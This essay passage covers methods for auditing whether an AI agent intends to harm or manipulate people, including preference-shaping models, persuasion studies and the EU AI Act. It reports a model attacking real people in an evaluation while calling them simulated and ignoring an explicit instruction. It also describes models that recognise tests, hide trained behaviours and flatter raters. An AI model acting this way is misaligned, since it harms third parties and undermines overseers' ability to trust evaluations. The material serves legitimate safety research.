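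They applied this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

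Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin, which suggests it had intended to get the user medical help. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It kept hinting after the user said "apple" but stopped once they said "banana".

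A third test was less convincing. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. An auditor who changes a prompt to hold one outcome fixed may change other things too.

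These demonstrations used a few prompts. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied the definition to many language models using multiple-choice questions. The largest models had near-perfect scores for intending helpful and harmless outcomes. None consistently intended unethical means to a goal, such as spreading rumours about a manager to get the manager's job.

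That second result is less reassuring than it sounds. A model counted as intending the unethical means only if it chose them when the goal required them and stopped when it didn't. Two Llama chat models typically chose the unethical option in both cases, so their behaviour didn't count as intentional. Such a test would also judge that a shaper didn't intend to harm its learner if it kept doing so after the harm stopped being useful.

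### Changing only the learner's payoffs

A better test for a shaper would keep its own payoffs fixed and change the learner's so that the usual steering hurts it. The learner still has to respond to steering as before. One way to arrange this is to add a cost of 8 points each time the learner cooperates, which arrives after the game and doesn't affect its learning. Think of a worker whose overtime damages her health years later. These are the new payoffs, with the shaper's first:

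| | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper cooperates** | 3, −5 | 0, 4 |
| **Shaper defects** | 4, −8 | 1, 1 |

The auditor runs the test with simulated learners and tells half the copies of the shaper about the cost. A selfish shaper has no reason to react, because its own payoffs are the same. If the shaper values each of the learner's points half as much as its own (w = 0.5), then once it knows about the cost, mutual cooperation is worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 to it and mutual defection is worth 1.5, so it should stop teaching the learner to cooperate.

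| What the informed shaper does | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Keeps steering as before | It gives the learner's loss little or no weight, or it didn't take in the information |
| Stops steering | It cares about the learner's loss, is obeying a payoff floor, or has recognised the test |
| Steers harder | It wants the learner to lose, or it misunderstood the information |

Varying the learner's cost per cooperative move would give a rough estimate of how much the shaper cares about the learner. Suppose the shaper maximises S + wL, chooses between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and has a teaching cost small enough to ignore. It then stops steering the learner towards cooperation once that cost per move exceeds 2/w + 2, which is 6 points for w = 0.5 and 12 for w = 0.2. At a cost of 4, a shaper with w = 0.5 would keep steering the learner into a loss, because its own gain would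 exceed w times that loss.

A shaper that only obeys a floor of 1 would also stop at a cost of 8, because steering would leave the learner with −5. The auditor can distinguish it from the shaper with w = 0.5 by lowering the floor to −10 in another set of runs. The floor-obeying shaper then exploits the learner again, but the shaper with w = 0.5 doesn't. A learner may be safe with either while the floor is in place, but only the shaper with w = 0.5 has a reason to protect the learner if the floor is missing or set too low.

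Some agents might keep steering because they can't adapt. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions a supervisor sometimes overrides. Some standard algorithms learn to work around the overrides, while others learn the same policy they would have learned without them, even if this lowers their reward. An agent's policy can therefore stay the same because of its learning algorithm rather than its motive.

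As a control, the auditor can lower the shaper's own payoff from cooperation. If the shaper ignores that loss too, its failure to react to the learner's loss shows little about its motives. The auditor can also announce a harmless change in similar words. If the shaper changes its behavior in response, it is probably reacting to the announcement.

The test is most useful when nobody knows the shaper's objective. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained their exploitative shaper only on its own payoffs, so an auditor could learn more from reading its reward function than from the test. A general-purpose language model has no reward function that an auditor can read to learn its objective.

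### When a model knows about the harm

The closest real case occurred in July 2026, during a security evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted cyberattacks on real people uninvolved in the evaluation, after stating in its reasoning that they were simulated.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. They inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the evaluation into the model's summary of its earlier work. The more evidence they inserted, the more likely the model was to say, when questioned separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 pieces. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

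Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, only three models showed clear evidence of a gap between their answers and their actions.

An auditor who asks a shaper whether its learner will lose may therefore get an accurate answer that has little to do with how the shaper behaves. The auditor also has a harder time telling what the shaper foresaw. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was reasoning towards whatever let it finish the task, but they call their evidence about the cause relatively indirect.

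They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outside party in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's were mostly harm or the limits of the task. If those reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack without those obstacles, even though it had the same score as Opus 5.5.

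### Shapers that recognise the test

The behavioural definition assumes that an agent responds to the change the auditor makes, but an agent that recognises a test may respond to the test instead. If it wants to look good, it may steer only when it believes no auditor is watching. It may also keep steering during the test because it has decided that nothing in the simulation is real, even though it would avoid harming a real learner.

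Models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. A model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

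These scores measure what models can do when asked. Models mention tests much less often when nobody asks. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned tests at a rate below 5% in every condition. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses a model trained to add a particular kind of note to its code only during tests. The model sometimes added these notes without mentioning a test in its reasoning.

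The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found little effect in open-weight reasoning models, and others in which reasoning about a test made models refuse more requests or take fewer covert actions. Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests made it more likely to misbehave in some cases, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).

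This uncertainty weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a shaper cares about the learner, and that a caring shaper would always stop steering. If an uncaring shaper would recognise the test and stop 40% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the shaper cares to 71%. If it would do so 80% of the time, a pass raises that chance to only 56%.

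Some evaluators have decided that a pass would mean too little to report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their recreation of the attack for a similar reason. They still recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model describes the situation as simulated, because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated too.

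### Searching for a hidden objective

The changed-payoff test requires the auditor to suspect a particular kind of harm, but other audits look for objectives nobody has named in advance. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. An AI agent acting as the investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

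The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which collected the model's continuations of many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. The success rate averaged over the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

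One of the hidden behaviours was a form of shaping, in which the model secretly steered conversations to try to make users emotionally attached to it. The investigator found this reliably through ordinary conversation, because the behaviour appeared in everyday replies. The investigator did worse with behaviours that depended on the situation. In one group of models, it noticed a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts without additional tools. A shaper that cooperates at first and exploits the learner later would probably be closer to these situation-dependent behaviours.

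The investigator had ten guesses, so a success rate of 58% doesn't mean that it could identify which guess was right. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often an investigator would flag a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours deliberately added by training may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own. But their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might find more.

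### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text is not a reliable record of their motives because it often leaves out what influenced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a result in which reasoning models that used a hint from researchers mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar gaps without planted hints, even in models trained to reason at length.

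An auditor can learn more about a shaper's intent from what it writes in its reasoning than from what it leaves out. If the shaper writes that it will cooperate until the learner trusts it and then defect, and it does so, the auditor has strong evidence that it planned the exploitation. If it never mentions the learner's payoff, it may have ignored the learner's loss or considered it without writing that down.

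*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to do the task. A model can decide whether to defect in a single round without writing anything. Planning how to change a learner over many rounds is harder, so a language model might have to work it out in writing, where an auditor could read it. But a shaper that learned its strategy through training may not need to plan at all.

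## What counts as better off when the learner is a person whose preferences change?

The Pareto test compares the learner's payoff with and without the shaping, so it needs one standard for both. A person's preferences may not provide one, because the shaping can change them.

Suppose a person always cooperates with a shaper that always defects. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, she gets 0 points a round, where mutual defection would give her 1. Over time, the shaper gets her to enjoy being useful, so each cooperative move is worth 3 points more to her. Compared with mutual defection, she loses 1 point a round by her old preferences and gains 2 by her new ones. An auditor who knew both sets of payoffs exactly would still have to decide which to use.

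Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research suggesting that people form preferences by acting and by interacting with tools and other people. For example, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. People also hold several kinds of preference at once, from passing wants and practical goals to long-term commitments and abstract values, and these can conflict.

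### When the AI can change what someone wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover changing preferences. At each step, the AI takes an action while the person is in some cognitive state θ, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect her judgement. The action can change θ as well as the outside world. Each θ is in effect a different self of the same person, with its own reward function Rθ that rates every possible action, including those the AI takes while she is in a different state.

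In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. His two selves rate a single step like this:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Original Bob** | 10 | −100 |
| **Influenced Bob** | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the reward Bob feels at the time. The first step of influence scores −100, because original Bob rates it, but each later step scores 100. Over two steps, influence totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although original Bob would rate ten steps of influence at −1,000.

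Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible selves who can't change back once influenced. If the influenced self can get a higher long-run average reward than the original self could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always choose to influence the person. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a long horizon makes an early loss worthwhile, but here the AI accepts that loss to change what the person wants.

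The system may influence a person even when all her selves would rather it didn't. In another of the paper's examples, the original self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but the system still chooses influence at every step except the last, because the influenced self scores both options higher than the original self does.

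### Choosing whose standard to use

One obvious remedy is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences, which protects Bob if he starts out as original Bob. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer learns his preferences, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will try to draw him back if he loses interest. Asking him again later may not help, because influenced Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories.

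This remedy also doesn't always prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he rates each step at −10 once he is a poet.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table lists whose standard each one uses and what it leads the AI to do, assuming that Bob starts out as his original self:

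| Objective | Standard for judging each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at that moment | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves expected without the AI | Leave alone | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at that moment, but preferences must develop as they would without the AI | Leave alone | Leave alone |
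| Myopic reward | The current self, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Some of these objectives are close to what developers already use. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems on clicks resembles the first objective, and that training language models on people's ratings of finished answers can resemble the second. A model trained on such ratings can earn higher ones by flattering the people who rate it.

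### A Pareto test across one person's selves

ParetoUD is the only objective of the eight that never leaves any of the person's selves worse off than if the AI had done nothing. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(π₀) for every θ the person could reach.

Here EUθ(π) is the total reward expected under π when the self θ rates every step, and π₀ is the policy of always doing nothing. ParetoUD then requires a Pareto efficient policy from this set, meaning that no other policy in the set is at least as good for every self and better for at least one.

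The inequality is a Pareto floor in which the parties are one person's possible selves and the baseline is π₀. Carroll and colleagues say that individual rationality inspired the inequality. Like any Pareto floor, it doesn't require the different selves' ratings to be on a common scale.

The rule allows some influence. In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but every self agrees that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career. Constrained real-time reward would leave Taylor stuck, because it forbids any change that wouldn't have happened without the AI.

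A selfish shaper could satisfy the same inequality by choosing, from the unambiguously desirable policies, the one that maximises its own payoff S(π). If a cookery school paid it for recruits, it would steer Taylor towards cooking. Taylor would still be better off than before by every self's standard, but the shaper would have chosen which self Taylor became.

Inaction is often the only policy that satisfies the inequality. For example, over ten steps, Bob rates inaction at 100 by his original preferences. A single step of influence lowers that total to −10, so any policy that influences him fails.

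That seems right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues show that the same ratings can describe a very different case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised and feels energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the recommender to convert Bob. A rule based only on the ratings has to treat the two cases alike, so anyone who wants to separate them needs a reason beyond the ratings to trust energised Diana more than influenced Bob.

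Requiring agreement from every reachable self also makes the rule stricter as the AI becomes more capable, because an AI with more power over someone's preferences can produce more selves that disagree. Suppose the AI could also persuade Taylor that being stuck is a fine way to live. That contented self would rate both careers below inaction, so the AI could no longer encourage either career.

The rule always permits inaction because inaction is its baseline, even when the person would rate the result badly. For example, if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, doing nothing turns him back, which influenced Bob rates at −1,000 over ten steps. What counts as inaction can also be unclear, since a news feed has to show something. Carroll and colleagues mention several baselines that researchers have used for social media, including posts in chronological order, random recommendations and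 no platform at all.

### Teaching, therapy and addictive content

Education is an awkward case because changing what pupils care about is often one of its aims. A pupil who dislikes algebra might rate each of ten lessons at −1 but value knowing algebra at 20, so tutoring is worth 10 to her in total. If the lessons work, she later rates each of them at +1 and the whole course at 30. Both totals are above the 0 she gets without the tutor, so the tutoring passes.

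If she values the knowledge at only 5 to begin with, her initial total is −5 and the tutor has to leave her alone, even though her later self would still rate the course at 30. The rule excludes pupils who don't yet see why the subject matters. Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions try to develop values such as fairness and self-regulation, and applying the rule to them would forbid a lot of ordinary teaching. A more sensible baseline for an AI tutor may be a human teacher, who would also have changed the pupil.

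Carroll and colleagues' therapy example is Charlie, who initially endorses his unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot that follows his initial preferences may encourage those patterns. The unambiguous-desirability rule would forbid encouraging them if a recovered Charlie would object, but it would also forbid treating them if the current Charlie objects. If he comes to the chatbot because he wants to change, the rule can allow treatment. If he doesn't want to change, a therapist would want to know whether he is capable of making that decision. Kanwal and Tran note that bioethicists use the idea of capacity to separate autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. The reward functions don't contain information about whether Charlie has that capacity.

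Whether planning further ahead helps with addictive content depends on how the content affects the user. Clickbait gives her more reward at first but makes her lose faith in the recommendations, so a system with a longer horizon will avoid it. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Content that makes people want more of it resembles Bob's case, and there a longer horizon makes the problem worse.

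The unambiguous-desirability rule blocks both kinds if some reachable self objects strongly enough. But a teenager may enjoy a feed now and crave it later, so both selves approve. The rule counts a self that would regret the lost time only if the teenager could become that self, and a sufficiently absorbing feed might prevent that. Estimates of what people want can also be wrong if they come from clicks, because people sometimes click on things they wish they hadn't seen.

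### Consent before, endorsement afterwards, or both

Under prior consent, the AI follows the wishes the person had before it influenced her. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Respecting her request lets her guard against temptation and keeps the assistant from soothing her health worries until she is content to eat badly.

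But Alice later asks the assistant to forget the agreement and order fast food. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have changed her mind for good reasons. Her prior consent holds her to the agreement in either case. Some philosophers also doubt that people can rationally choose an experience that will change who they are, because people can't judge such an experience until they have had it. The reluctant algebra pupil can't give very informed consent to coming to enjoy algebra.

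Relying on later endorsement avoids this difficulty, because the person judging has lived through the change. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by Paul and Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The pupil who came to enjoy algebra easily meets this standard, but so does influenced Bob. A shaper that can change preferences can also produce the endorsement, so endorsement becomes weaker evidence of benefit as the shaper's influence grows.

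Pettigrew would require people to agree, both before and after a nudge, that it is beneficial. This rule forbids converting Bob, because he objects beforehand. The drawback of this extra protection is that it also forbids nudging Diana or a pupil who needs persuading. Carroll and colleagues also discuss the rule, and describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of it to plans with many steps.

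How the designer divides up a plan can change whether it counts as leaving the person better off. Suppose a recommender moves Bob towards conspiracy theories over 20 weeks. He may approve of each week's small change both before and after it happens, yet in week 1 he might reject the person he becomes by week 20. The designer would catch this by asking each of Bob's selves to rate the whole plan, rather than asking for consent to each step.

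Agreement before and after also means little if the AI obtained the first agreement by misleading him. Kanwal and Tran therefore want changes in values to be coherent, grounded in good information and endorsed on reflection, with limits that prevent manipulation. These conditions could help distinguish Diana's trainer from Bob's recommender, although a designer would still have to decide what counts as manipulation.

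### How much AI systems change people

There is good evidence that AI systems can change people's opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it with an AI system or a human. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

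The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The advantage seems to come mainly from volume. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters.

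In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

Most of the change didn't last. In September 2026, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

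So a single conversation mostly changes what people say or do at the time, which can be enough for a shaper that wants something only once. The charity kept the first donation even though donors were no more generous later. This momentary influence is closer to outplaying someone than to shaping what they learn, and a test for lasting changes in preferences would miss what the person gave up.

Even the remaining 1.9 points may not reflect a change in preferences. A person who learns a new fact about a policy can change her opinion of it while wanting the same things as before. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs in a person's cognitive state, but they think it would be odd to count a mere change of belief as a change in the reward function.

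Repeated influence could have larger effects. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether further conversations sustain or compound the change, the question that matters most for an assistant someone uses every day. They also did not preregister their follow-up. The extortion experiments described earlier tracked how people adapted over many rounds, but not whether the new habits lasted after the game.

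These findings are also a reason not to rely on later endorsement. People in the study could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had lied, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. So someone may sincerely say that a conversation taught her something when much of it was false.

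The direction of influence depends largely on who uses the system. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy beliefs, others in which chatbots talked people into them, and 2025 research in which AI dialogues shifted voters' preferences. Kanwal and Tran mention a more clearly helpful case, in which simple automated agents raised overall cooperation in a network by encouraging it between selected pairs of people.

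### The European Union's ban on manipulation

European law already prohibits some influence of this kind. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the technique substantially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or to someone else.

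All of these conditions have to hold together, according to the German regulator's guidance, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. A Pareto condition differs from the ban in several ways:

| | Pareto condition | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | Payoffs without the shaping | The decision the person would otherwise have taken |
| **Loss required for a breach** | Any loss | Significant harm |
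| **Methods covered** | All | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques |
| **People protected** | Whoever the designer includes | The person, other people and groups |

The Pareto condition is stricter than the Act about small losses. An assistant that tricks each user into a purchase that leaves her slightly worse off would breach the condition, but under the Act a regulator would also have to show that the harm was significant. The Act restricts only certain techniques, so it doesn't limit an assistant that leaves someone worse off through open and honest argument.

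The Act can be stricter about people outside the interaction, because it could prohibit a deceptive deal that benefits both buyer and seller but seriously harms a third person.

Neither standard bans manipulation in itself. A system that secretly steered someone into saving more for retirement, and left her better off, could satisfy the Pareto condition and also avoid the ban because it did no harm. Someone who values autonomy for its own sake might object that both standards allow this.

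Regulators may find the Act easier to apply because it covers distortion that is either the objective or the effect of the system. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban can apply without intention to manipulate. A regulator therefore doesn't need evidence about a shaper's aims, which is hard to get from an audit.

But changing preferences cause trouble for the Act too. It compares a person's decision with the one she would have made without the influence, which gives some weight to her uninfluenced preferences. It doesn't specify whether harm should be judged by her preferences before or after the influence. This may rarely matter in practice, since losing money or falling ill is bad by most people's standards. It matters much more for someone like Bob, who is now glad that the system changed him.
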